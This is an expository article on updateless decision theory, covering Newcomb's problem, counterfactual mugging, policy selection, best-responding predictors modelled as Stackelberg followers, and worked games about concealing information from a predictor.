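# Predictors that best-respond to an agent's whole policy in updateless decision theory

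## Predictors, policies and updateless choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Decision theorists disagree mainly about which probabilities to use. The disagreement matters most when the agent faces a predictor, which is something that forecasts the agent's behaviour and acts on the forecast. In thought experiments the predictor is often a nearly omniscient being named Omega, but a bank that judges whether a borrower will repay is also a predictor, though a less accurate one.

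Updateless decision theory, or UDT, is a proposal for choosing well in a world that contains predictors. An updateless agent works out a complete plan as though it had not yet observed anything, then follows that plan whatever it sees. Wei Dai described the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an August 2009 post on the discussion site LessWrong. The online reference entry *Updateless decision theories*, on Arbital, lists Dai and Vladimir Nesov as co-inventors. UDT grew out of a puzzle that philosophers had by then debated for forty years.

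### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had devised it. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the predictor a record of 99% correct forecasts.

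| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sums up the two standard theories as two questions an agent might ask: which act would cause the best outcome, and which act would be the best news. Under causal decision theory, the agent asks the first question and takes both boxes, because the million is either already there or not, and the transparent box adds 1,000 dollars in both cases.

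Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its choice as evidence about what the opaque box contains, and it takes only that box. One-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, compared with 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 for two-boxing.

Critics of the causal theory point out that one-boxers end up rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, its defenders answer that the problem rewards irrationality. They can grant that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast, and still hold that one-boxing is the wrong act after the forecast. What the evidential theory recommends is also disputed. Ellery Eells argued that it too leads to two-boxing, because an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about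 the forecast from its act.

Causal theorists concede that the question of what to do now can have a different answer from the question of what sort of agent to be. UDT gives priority to the second question and derives the act from its answer.

### Choosing a plan before seeing anything

A *history* is a finite sequence of observations after which the agent may have to act. A *policy* specifies an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible history, including histories that never occur. The *ex ante value* of a policy is its expected utility, calculated before the agent observes anything. It is the sum, over every possible course of events, of that course's utility times the probability it would have if the agent followed the policy.

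In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing informative before choosing, so there is one history and a policy is a choice between one box and two. If utility is measured in dollars, the ex ante values are the 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing already calculated, so an updateless agent one-boxes, as does an ordinary evidential agent. The two agents can choose differently only if they learn something before choosing.

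Nesov posed the following problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* in March 2009, with larger stakes than those used here. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid the 10 dollars on tails. Omega is honest and predicts perfectly. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails.

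The only history at which the agent has a decision to make is the one in which it sees tails. The two policies therefore compare like this:

- Pay on tails: ½ × 100 + ½ × (−10) = 45
- Refuse on tails: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

Before the toss, paying is worth 45 dollars more than refusing. (In Nesov's version the sums are 100 and 10,000 dollars, and the difference is 4,950.) Once the agent sees tails, though, paying just loses it 10 dollars. A causal agent refuses because paying brings about nothing good. An evidential agent also refuses, because it already knows how the coin fell and paying would not be evidence of a better result. Yet either agent would gladly have signed a contract to pay before the toss. Economists call this kind of reversal dynamic inconsistency, and the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* applies the term to both causal and evidential decision theory. LessWrong's reference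 page on the problem notes that almost nobody disputes the value of the contract. The disagreement is about what an agent should do if it never had the chance to sign one.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that, to act as it would have contracted to act, an agent has to choose a policy instead of a single act and stop conditioning on what it has observed. Choosing a policy doesn't help on its own, because an agent that rules out heads before comparing policies still finds that refusing leaves it 10 dollars better off. An updateless agent that sees tails carries out the part of its plan for tails, but still gives the heads branch the weight it had when the agent drew up the plan.

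The obvious objection to paying is that the reward goes to an agent that doesn't exist, the one that would have seen heads. A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem collects the million itself. Defenders of paying can point to a symmetric variant, which Chris Leong and Vladimir Slepnev proposed independently. Omega asks for 100 dollars whichever way the coin falls, then pays 10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays ends up with 9,900 either way, while an agent that considers only the branch it is in refuses both times and gets nothing. So ignoring the other branch can leave an agent worse off in every branch. The variant doesn't settle the original case, though, because there the agent who sees tails and pays loses 10 dollars and gets nothing back.

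Another worry is that a policy's ex ante value always depends on the agent's starting beliefs about which predictors exist, so an updateless agent with odd beliefs about this will follow odd policies. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a rival predictor, No-mega, that rewards exactly those agents who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose No-mega also gives 100 dollars, and let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying Omega is then worth 45 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth 100 × p. Another reader, using stakes in the same ratio, calculated that paying is the better policy only if p is below 9/29, about 31%.

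### From single actions to whole policies

Dai's 2009 version, now usually called UDT1.0, did not yet choose whole policies. Dai modeled the agent as a program, S, that receives an input X (everything it remembers and perceives) and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, or several candidate programs, and S may run inside it in more than one place. Dai wrote counterfactual mugging in this form. If the coin lands one way, the world program runs S and deducts money if S returns "give". If the coin lands the other way, the world program runs a subroutine that predicts S's output and adds the prize if the prediction is "give". What S returns when Omega asks for money therefore affects the result in both cases.

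McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule compactly. Let E be one complete way in which the world programs might run, and let U(E) be its utility. A function M, the agent's "mathematical intuition", gives the probability M(X, Y, E) that the programs would run in way E if the agent returned Y on input X. UDT1.0 returns the output with the highest value of

EUₓ(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

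where the sum covers every E. Nothing in the formula removes the branches that X rules out, which is why a UDT1.0 agent pays Omega. Dai left the origin of M as an open problem.

In February 2010 Dai reported a flaw. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and picks option A or option B without communicating with the other. If they pick differently, each gets 10 dollars; otherwise neither gets anything. Copy 1 has to work out what picking A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it assumes that copy 2 will pick the same option, both A and B lead to nothing. If it assumes that copy 2 will pick differently, A and B look equally good, so it may as well take A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so again neither gets anything.

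Dai's repair was UDT1.1. The agent sets its input aside and evaluates entire input-output mappings. For each mapping f it computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

and then it looks up what the best mapping prescribes for the input it actually received. Such a mapping is a policy in the sense defined above. In the copying problem there are four of them, and two are optimal: "A if 1, B if 2" and the reverse. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they end up with different options and collect the money. One could also rescue UDT1.0 by giving it an M that already links the two choices correctly, but then whoever writes M has to solve the coordination problem beforehand.

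Besides ties, coordination failures can cause trouble. We can treat the agent at each history as a separate player in a game. If every player ranks outcomes by the same ex ante value, they have no conflict of interest, but they can still settle on a poor set of choices. Such a set can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

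A button game in Slepnev's *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* can be turned into a problem with a predictor. Omega tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and asks for a number, 1 or 2. Omega has already predicted what the agent would answer after each result. It pays $100 if the agent's policy is to answer 1 after either result, $200 if the policy is to answer 2 after either result, and nothing if the answers differ. Suppose the agent sees heads and assumes it would have answered 1 on tails. Answering 1 then earns $100 and answering 2 earns nothing, so it answers 1. The same reasoning after tails also leads it to answer 1. Each choice is optimal given the other, but the agent earns $100 less than it could have. A UDT1.1 agent compares all four policies and answers 2 after either result. This policy is also an equilibrium. Slepnev observes that the best joint plan is always an equilibrium when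 all players have the same utility function, because no player can gain by departing from it.

Slepnev doesn't think UDT1.1 is meant for selecting among equilibria. In the original button game, two players sit in separate rooms and receive no differing observations. If they are identical, they must act alike, so UDT1.0 only has to compare payoffs of 100 and 200. In Slepnev's view, UDT1.0 fails when observations differ, as in a second game where an experimenter tells each player which button to press and pays both 500 dollars if both obey. A respondent replied that UDT1.0 succeeds even in the first game only by assuming the right correlation between the players. In the coin version the observations do differ, so UDT1.0 isn't guaranteed to succeed on either Slepnev's account or the respondent's.

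Choosing policies instead of individual actions also settles much of the dispute between causal and evidential theorists. MacDermott and colleagues find that updateless versions of both theories one-box in Newcomb's problem, because the forecast depends on the policy causally as well as evidentially. The two versions disagree when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin that runs the same program. The updateless causal agent defects, since changing its own policy has no physical effect on the twin's. For such cases, Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a second ingredient of UDT besides policy selection, which is that the agent reasons as if it were fixing the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. The disagreement between the two theories does not arise when a predictor takes the policy itself as its input.

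### Three questions about a predictor

UDT1.1 yields a recommendation only after someone has specified how each policy affects what happens. If a predictor is involved, this requires answering three questions about the predictor.

A predictor might forecast one action or the whole policy. In Newcomb's problem the two coincide. In counterfactual mugging Omega needs only the policy's entry for tails, while in the number game it needs the entries for both results. Arbital describes the problems suited to updateless theories as those in which the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any input, not just the input it gets. There is also a logical reason to forecast the whole policy. If the agent sees the forecast before it acts, as it does when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, it can plan to do the opposite, and then no forecast of a single action can be right. MacDermott and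 colleagues avoid this contradiction by making accurate forecasts depend on the agent's decision rule. No plan can falsify a forecast of what the agent would do after each possible observation.

Omega in the problems above is a fixed-rule predictor. It fills a box or pays a prize under stated conditions, and its goals are unspecified. A best-responding predictor instead chooses whatever best serves its own goals given the agent's policy. This difference can reverse the recommendation. If Omega cared only about keeping its money, it would leave the opaque box empty against every policy, so two-boxing would yield 1,000 dollars and one-boxing would yield nothing. In counterfactual mugging it would never pay out on heads, so the policy of paying would be worth ½ × (−10) = −5 and the agent should refuse. A bank that profits from repaid loans and loses on defaults will lend to an agent if and only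 if the agent's policy is to repay. This resembles one of Omega's rules, but it follows from the bank's interests and doesn't have to be stipulated.

One-boxing and paying can be the better policies even if the predictor is less accurate than the stories suggest. Let q be the probability of a correct forecast, whatever the agent's policy. One-boxing has the higher ex ante value if q × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which holds for any q above 50.05%. In counterfactual mugging with a payment of 10 and a prize of 100, paying is better if q is above 55%. A single number may be too simple, however, because a predictor might forecast some policies well and others badly, or have less computing power than the agent.

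In the model examined from here on, the predictor foresees the agent's whole policy without error and plays a best response to it. Later sections relax each of these assumptions.

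## The model: a predictor that takes the whole policy as its input

The formula for UDT1.1 includes the predictor only implicitly, as part of M, the function that gives the probability of each course of events under each mapping. To see what a particular kind of predictor implies, we have to write M out explicitly.

In a finite case, let O be a set of possible observations and A a set of possible actions. The problem lasts n steps, and in each step the agent acts and then observes something. A history h is a string of fewer than n observations, and the agent starts with the empty string. Let π denote a policy.

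A *policy-dependent environment* is a function e that takes a policy π and a history h and returns the probability of each possible next observation o, written e(o | π, h). In an ordinary environment, the next observation can depend on what the agent has done so far, but not on what it would have done in another branch. In a policy-dependent environment, it can depend on both. In counterfactual mugging, for example, what the agent observes after heads depends on π(tails).

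A deterministic policy and a history fix every action so far, so e needs no separate argument for actions. If the agent randomises, both the action it draws and the probabilities it draws from can matter. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a class of decision problems in which transitions and rewards take the state, the action and the policy as separate inputs.

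The probability of a complete sequence of observations z = o₁o₂…oₙ is the product of the step-by-step probabilities:

P(z | π) = e(o₁ | π, empty) × e(o₂ | π, o₁) × … × e(oₙ | π, o₁…oₙ₋₁)

If U(z) is the agent's utility for the sequence, with gains and losses included among the observations, the ex ante value of the policy is

V(π) = Σ P(z | π) × U(z),

where the sum covers every complete sequence. UDT1.1 selects the policy with the highest V(π).

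### From a predictor's goals to an environment

With a best-responding predictor, the world's reaction to a policy follows from the predictor's goals and knowledge, whereas e does not explain the reaction. Let ω be a state of the world with prior probability μ(ω). The predictor receives a signal s, which may be private information about ω or something the agent did. It has a finite set of responses and its own utility function W.

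Because the predictor knows π, it knows how likely it was to receive s in each state, P(s | ω, π). Bayes' rule then gives the probability it should assign to ω:

P(ω | s, π) = μ(ω) × P(s | ω, π) / Σ μ(ω′) × P(s | ω′, π),

where the sum covers every state ω′. (If s has probability zero under π, the denominator is zero and the rule gives no answer, a gap that a later section takes up.) The predictor picks the response r with the highest expected utility,

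Σ P(ω | s, π) × W(ω, s, r, π),

where the sum covers every ω, and W(ω, s, r, π) is what the predictor can expect in state ω if it responds with r and the agent goes on following π. Write r(π, s) for the response it picks. The agent's ex ante value is then

V(π) = Σ μ(ω) × P(s | ω, π) × U(ω, s, r(π, s), π),

summed over every state and signal, with U defined for the agent as W is for the predictor. The policy enters this formula through what the predictor sees, through how it responds, and through what the agent does afterwards. Together these fix the probability of every observation after every history that can occur, which is the information that e contains.

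A loan application shows the steps with numbers. A firm learns whether its business is sound or weak, each with probability ½, and decides whether to apply to a bank that cannot tell sound firms from weak ones. The bank gains 10 by lending to a sound firm, which will repay, and loses 50 by lending to a weak one, which cannot. The loan is worth 20 to a sound firm and 5 to a weak one.

If the firm's policy is to apply in both cases, the bank learns nothing from an application. Lending has an expected utility of ½ × 10 − ½ × 50 = −20, so the bank refuses and the firm gets 0. If the policy is to apply only when the business is sound, the bank can infer from an application that the business is sound, so it lends. This policy has an ex ante value of ½ × 20 = 10. A firm that finds itself weak could gain 5 by applying if the bank's willingness to lend were already settled. An updateless firm doesn't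 apply when weak, because if its policy were to do so, the bank would refuse to lend even when the business is sound.

### The agent as leader

In economics, this is a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. In Heinrich von Stackelberg's original version from the 1930s, one firm announces how much it will produce and a second firm then chooses its own output. According to Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, the leader must be unable to go back on its commitment, and the follower must see the commitment before moving. An updateless agent meets both requirements without signing or announcing anything, provided that the predictor knows its policy. The agent will carry out the policy whatever it observes, so it is the leader and the predictor is the follower. This holds even if the predictor acts first in time, as when it fills a box the day before the agent arrives,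 because its act still depends on the policy.

The leader may also commit to how it will act throughout a long sequence of moves. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) studies leaders who fix in advance what they will do in every state of a game tree, including states that play may never reach. If the predictor moves more than once, its best response is also a plan, covering every situation in which it might have to move.

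Prediction itself can also make the predicted player a leader. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) start with a game in which both players move at once, then let one pay to simulate the other and learn what it will do. If simulation is subsidised, the first player always simulates, and the second becomes a Stackelberg leader. In their main example, a saver called Alice can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI system. If the system cooperates, Alice and the company split a $50,000 profit equally, but the company could instead take the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money in every equilibrium. If she always simulates, the company does best by instructing its system to cooperate, and each side gains $25,000.

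Alice chooses whether to predict. Kovařík and colleagues remark that predictors in the literature on Newcomb's problem usually lack that choice and just follow a fixed procedure. The predictor modelled here is in between, because it pursues goals but is given the policy instead of choosing whether to predict it.

### A game with two actions and two responses

Conitzer illustrates the leader's advantage with the following game. The agent picks Top or Bottom, the predictor picks Left or Right, and the agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

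| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Top dominates Bottom because it earns the agent 1 more in either column. If the two sides choose simultaneously and neither can foresee the other's choice, the column player expects Top and picks Left, so both get 1.

Now suppose the predictor takes the agent's policy as input. Against Top it still picks Left, and the agent gets 1. Against Bottom it picks Right, because that earns the predictor 1 instead of 0, and the agent gets 2. So the agent does better with Bottom, the dominated action. As Conitzer notes, just announcing "Bottom" would not have been enough. The agent would then gain by switching to Top, and an opponent who anticipated the switch would play Left.

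The game is Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. Top means taking both boxes, and Bottom means taking only the opaque one. The transparent box contains 1, and the predictor either puts 2 in the opaque box (Right) or leaves it empty (Left). These prizes give the agent the payoffs in the table. The predictor gets 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so a best-responding predictor can act like Omega in the original problem.

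The agent can do better still by randomising. Let p be the probability of Bottom. Left earns the predictor 1 − p and Right earns it p, so it picks Left if p is below ½ and Right if p is above ½. The agent's ex ante value is:

- if p < ½: V(p) = 1 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 1 − p
- if p > ½: V(p) = 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 3 − p

At p = 0.51 the agent expects 2.49, and at p = 0.501 it expects 2.499. At exactly ½ the predictor is indifferent, and the agent gets 2.5 if the predictor picks Right but only 0.5 if it picks Left.

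This works only if the predictor knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If it could foresee the draw, it would answer every Top with Left and every Bottom with Right, and the even mixture would average 1.5. No mixture could then beat always playing Bottom, which gives the agent 2. Kovařík and colleagues study games of this kind, where simulation reveals the action itself.

A third kind of predictor runs the agent's program once and reacts to the result. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2014) represents Omega in counterfactual mugging this way. The problem becomes a game tree with a single player, and Omega's simulation is a second decision point that the agent cannot tell apart from the real one. The agent can randomise separately at each point. In the small Newcomb problem above, the simulated agent picks Bottom with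 probability p, so the opaque box is full with probability p whatever the real agent then picks. The ex ante value is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, which is highest when the agent always plays Bottom. Bell and colleagues use the same rule for their version of Newcomb's problem.

This sampling predictor and the best-responding one react identically to every deterministic policy, but the agent should always play Bottom against the sampling predictor and mix almost evenly against the best-responding one. Some agents may be unable to randomise. In a reply to cousin_it, Scott Garrabrant imagined Omega simulating a deterministic machine and putting a dollar in whichever of two boxes it predicts the machine won't pick. The machine can never win the dollar without an outside source of randomness.

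### Ties, and problems with no best policy

The even mixture is worth 2.5 only if the predictor, when indifferent, breaks the tie in the agent's favour. Game theorists commonly assume that a follower does this. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) calls the result by its standard name, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Bošanský and colleagues build the assumption into their definition by maximising over the leader's strategies and the follower's best responses together.

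The assumption favors the agent, but little in this game depends on it. The agent can play Bottom with probability 0.501, which gives the predictor a strict reason to pick Right and loses the agent only a thousandth of a point. The assumption also ensures that an optimal policy exists. If the predictor picked Left at the tie, p = ½ would yield 0.5, and as p fell toward ½ from above, the value would rise toward 2.5 without reaching it. No policy would then have the highest ex ante value, so UDT1.1 would give no recommendation, though the agent could still settle for a policy within some small margin of 2.5.

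The jump at p = ½ causes the trouble. Bell and colleagues observe that an optimal policy always exists if the environment varies continuously with the policy, but may not exist otherwise. A best-responding predictor can create a jump wherever it switches from one response to another. Breaking ties in the agent's favour ensures that an optimal policy exists. For each response, the policies against which it is optimal form a closed set, meaning one that includes its boundary, and the agent's value varies continuously within that set. The value therefore has a maximum there, and with finitely many responses the agent can take the largest of these maxima.

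An agent that can randomise often has a reason to move towards an exact tie, although Kovařík and colleagues point out that a tie between two responses to a single action has probability zero if payoffs are drawn at random. If the firm in the loan example applies with probability x when it is weak, its ex ante value is 10 + 2.5x as long as the bank lends, and the bank lends as long as 10 exceeds 50x. The firm therefore wants x to be as large as the bank will tolerate, which is 1/5. At that point the bank exactly breaks even and the policy is worth 10.5.

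A small adjustment doesn't help if two responses are equally good for the predictor whatever the agent does. The agent's value may then fall anywhere in an interval, depending on how the predictor breaks ties. Conitzer cites a proof by von Stengel and Zamir that this interval is nevertheless more favourable to the agent than the corresponding interval for Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game.

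If the predictor breaks ties in the agent's favour, an agent that can randomise is never worse off as leader than in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. It can commit to its equilibrium strategy, and the predictor's equilibrium strategy is then a best response. A deterministic agent has no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it must commit to a single move, so it loses every time to an opponent who knows that move.

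### What best response rules out

The general function e can attach any consequence to any feature of a policy. In the extreme case, it gives the agent the best outcome if its policy is exactly π* and the worst outcome otherwise. The match must include what the agent would do at histories that never occur. Such an environment exists for every policy π*, however foolish, so without restrictions on the environments, the instruction to maximise ex ante value excludes no policy.

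Assuming a best-responding predictor is one such restriction. If two policies lead to the same probabilities of outcomes against every response open to the predictor, and the predictor cares only about outcomes, then each response is worth the same to it against either policy, and the same responses are optimal. If it also breaks ties by outcomes alone, it treats the two policies alike and the agent gets the same value from both. For example, two policies might differ only in what the agent would do on seeing a third box, when nothing the predictor can do would ever produce one. Such a predictor has no reason to reward one of these policies and punish the other, as a "do exactly as I say" environment can.

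The predictor has to compare every response it could make, including those it rejects. A bank may refuse a loan because of what the borrower would do with the money. The borrower's plan then affects the outcome even though the borrower never acts on it.

Both conditions on the predictor are necessary. A predictor that wants obedience for its own sake has preferences about policies as well as outcomes, and it could enforce any instruction. A predictor with no preferences could do the same, because all its responses to any policy are equally good for it, so any rule for choosing among them counts as a best response. The best-response assumption constrains the predictor only to the extent that its goals determine its response.

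This assumption also limits how a predictor can treat randomisation. In the game above, the expected utility of a response against a mixture is a weighted average of its utilities against Top and against Bottom. A response that is optimal against both actions is therefore optimal against every mixture of them. By contrast, a general environment could reward Top, reward Bottom and punish any agent that mixes the two. Kovařík and colleagues make the same assumption about their simulator and note that it therefore never carries out a threat when doing so would be against its own interest. They acknowledge that this limits where their results apply.

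How realistic the restriction is depends on who does the predicting. Bell and colleagues discuss self-driving cars, which other drivers may cut off once they know that the cars always yield. Much of this behavior looks like best response. But most people do not reason rationally about rare disasters such as crashes, and they work with a simplified picture of the car's policy. Bell and colleagues therefore allow environments that react arbitrarily. They concede that game theory can make recommendations and predictions for all the parties at once, while their own model covers a single agent in a given environment.

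### The cost of finding the best policy

Let |O| and |A| be the numbers of observations and actions. There are N = 1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ⁿ⁻¹ histories, and a deterministic policy picks one of |A| actions at each, so there are |A| to the power N such policies. N grows exponentially with the number of steps, and it is itself an exponent, so the number of policies grows double-exponentially. With two observations and two actions the figures are:

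| Steps | Histories | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

Writing down an environment is no easier, because it takes a probability for each combination of policy, history and next observation. At five steps, that is about 67 billion independent numbers. There are even more possible environments. The search also has no general shortcut, because any unchecked policy might be the one that a "do exactly as I say" environment rewards. An updateless agent needs all this information in its prior before it observes anything.

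A best-responding predictor makes the description much shorter, since payoffs, prior probabilities and a list of responses replace the table of reactions. In a one-shot game the search is also fast. Conitzer describes a method from a 2006 paper he wrote with Tuomas Sandholm on computing the best strategy to commit to. For each response, the method finds the best mixture among those that make that response optimal, then it picks the best of these mixtures. In the game above, the best mixture that makes Left optimal is p = 0, worth 1, and the best that makes Right optimal is p = ½, worth 2.5. Each search is a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints and can be solved in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, also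 let the leader promise utility transfers that depend on the outcome. Some versions of that problem can still be solved in polynomial time. Others are NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for them would prove P = NP.

The best commitment is harder to compute in games with several steps. According to Bošanský and colleagues, it is easy to compute if the players take turns, see every move and face no chance events. Adding either chance or hidden information makes the problem NP-hard, although their algorithms can efficiently approximate the optimum if chance is the only addition. Counterfactual mugging includes a coin toss, and the firm in the loan example has information hidden from the bank. Running time here is measured relative to the size of the game tree, which usually grows exponentially with the number of steps.

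## Hiding information from a predictor that knows the plan

In the loan example, an updateless firm that learns it is weak doesn't apply, because a policy of applying when weak would change what the bank infers about every applicant. An agent's action in one branch can affect a predictor's beliefs in another, even if the predictor doesn't want to reward or punish anyone. Scott Garrabrant devised a card game that isolates this effect. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the game to explain why updateless decision theory is useful.

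### The card game

An agent receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and it may show the card to a predictor. The predictor then states a probability p that the card is high. The agent loses p² dollars whichever card it holds, so it wants p to be as low as possible. The predictor loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. They play once, in separate rooms, so if the agent hides the card, the predictor can base p only on its knowledge of the agent's policy.

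The predictor's losses follow a proper scoring rule, which means that it does best by stating what it really believes. If it believes the card is high with probability b, its expected loss is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b),

which is smallest when p = b and nowhere else. This predictor therefore has exactly one best response to any belief, and ties never arise.

The agent has four policies that don't involve randomising:

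| Policy | p if the card is low | p if the card is high | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | ½ | ½ | ¼ |
| Show only a low card | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Show only a high card | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Always show | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Under each of the last three policies, the predictor always knows the card. If the agent shows one kind of card and hides the other, hiding a card reveals which kind it is.

Suppose the agent sees that its card is low. If it shows the card, it loses nothing, which is the best result the game allows, while hiding the card costs it 25 cents. An agent that considers only the branch it is in will show the card. But a predictor that knows this will take a hidden card to be high, so the agent loses a dollar whenever its card is high. Hiding low cards costs the agent 25 cents when its card is low and saves it 75 cents when its card is high, and the two cases are equally likely.

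Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, since in both the agent accepts a loss after one chance result in order to do better after the other. In counterfactual mugging, a stipulated rule rewards the agent for accepting the loss, but in the card game the reward follows from the predictor's interest in being accurate. An organisation follows the same policy if it answers every question on some subject with "we can neither confirm nor deny", even when a denial would be true and convenient.

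Randomising whether to show the card doesn't help. Half of all cards are high, so the predictor's stated probability p averages ½ under any policy. The expected loss is the average of p², which equals the square of the average of p plus the variance of p, or ¼ plus the variance. Never showing the card keeps the variance at zero, and any policy that sometimes shows it raises the variance and therefore the loss.

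Suppose the agent always hides a high card and shows a low one with probability q. Then:

- The agent hides its card with probability ½ + ½(1 − q) = (2 − q)/2.
- When the agent hides its card, the predictor states p = ½ ÷ (2 − q)/2 = 1/(2 − q).
- The expected loss is (2 − q)/2 × 1/(2 − q)² = 1/(2(2 − q)).

The average loss rises smoothly from 25 cents at q = 0 to 50 cents at q = 1, and is about 26.3 cents at q = 0.1. Showing a low card one time in ten hardly helps the agent even when it has one. Its average loss with a low card falls only from 25 cents to 24.9, because the other nine times the predictor assigns a higher probability to a high card. With a high card, the agent's loss rises from 25 cents to 27.7.

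Hiding both cards is the best policy here because the agent loses p² dollars, which makes a confident "high" from the predictor especially expensive. If the agent lost p dollars instead, every policy would cost it 50 cents on average. If it lost √p dollars, hiding both cards would cost about 71 cents and showing both would cost an average of 50 cents, so an updateless agent would always show its card.

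### What happens if the agent decides after looking

Economists have studied similar games since the early 1980s. In these games, an informed "sender" can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, and a "receiver" acts on what it learns. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, recount the classic "unravelling" result of Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The sender reveals everything in every equilibrium if it picks its message after learning the facts, always wants to push the receiver's action in the same direction, and faces a receiver with a fine enough range of actions. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains that the receiver assumes the worst of a sender who conceals something, so concealment doesn't benefit the sender.

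In a version with three cards, the cards are worth 0, ½ and 1, with equal probability. The predictor states its best estimate of the card's value, and the agent loses the square of that estimate in dollars. If the agent hides every card, the estimate is ½ and the loss is 25 cents. But an agent holding the 0 would rather show it. Once the predictor expects this, its estimate for a hidden card rises to ¾, so an agent holding the ½ would rather show that too. The predictor can then infer that any hidden card is the 1, so hiding it conceals nothing. The agent's average loss rises to (0 + ¼ + 1)/3 dollars, or about 42 cents, even though the agent expected to lose less each time it chose to show a card.

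In information design, the sender instead commits to a disclosure strategy before learning the facts. An updateless agent is in the same position if the predictor knows its policy. Titova and Zhang ask when a sender could do equally well without commitment, assuming that the receiver has finitely many actions. They find that some optimal committed outcome must meet two conditions: the receiver's action is certain in each state, and the sender does at least as well in every state as if it had revealed everything. Their theorem doesn't directly cover the card game, in which p can take any value between 0 and 1. But the second condition is necessary there too, and secrecy violates it because an agent with a low card loses 25 cents by hiding it and nothing by showing it. The agent will therefore show a low card unless it is following a plan.

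With a cruder predictor, commitment may be unnecessary. Suppose the predictor could only accuse the agent of holding a high card or do nothing, and accused it only when more than 60% confident. An agent that never showed its card would never be accused. It would gain nothing by showing a low card, so it would keep the card hidden even if it decided after looking, and the predictor would learn nothing about the card. An updateless agent has the advantage when it must accept a worse outcome in one branch to get a better outcome in another.

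The agent has that advantage only if its plan covers the situation it is in. Demski and Garrabrant regard this as a serious difficulty, because a realistic agent is smaller than its world and must be able to think of possibilities its earlier self did not foresee.

### Coins and signals

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes another game in which an agent can gain by keeping a predictor ignorant. A fair coin lands, and only the agent sees the result. The agent then says "Up" or "Down". A Demon that has already predicted the agent's strategy hears the word and guesses how the coin landed, earning 1 point if it is right. The agent's payoffs are as follows:

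| Coin and word | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

If the Demon expects the same word after heads and tails, it learns nothing from hearing that word and tosses its own coin to decide what to guess. It also tosses a coin if it hears a word it didn't expect in either case.

The four policies that don't involve randomising are worth:

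| Policy | Average after heads | Average after tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Up | 220 | 34 | 127 |
| Up on heads, Down on tails | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Down on heads, Up on tails | 0 | 28 | 14 |
| Always Down | 0 | 22 | 11 |

An updateless agent that has to pick one of these says Up after both heads and tails. It gives up 10 points after tails because if it said Down, the Demon would know that Up means heads, and the agent would lose 180 points when the coin landed heads.

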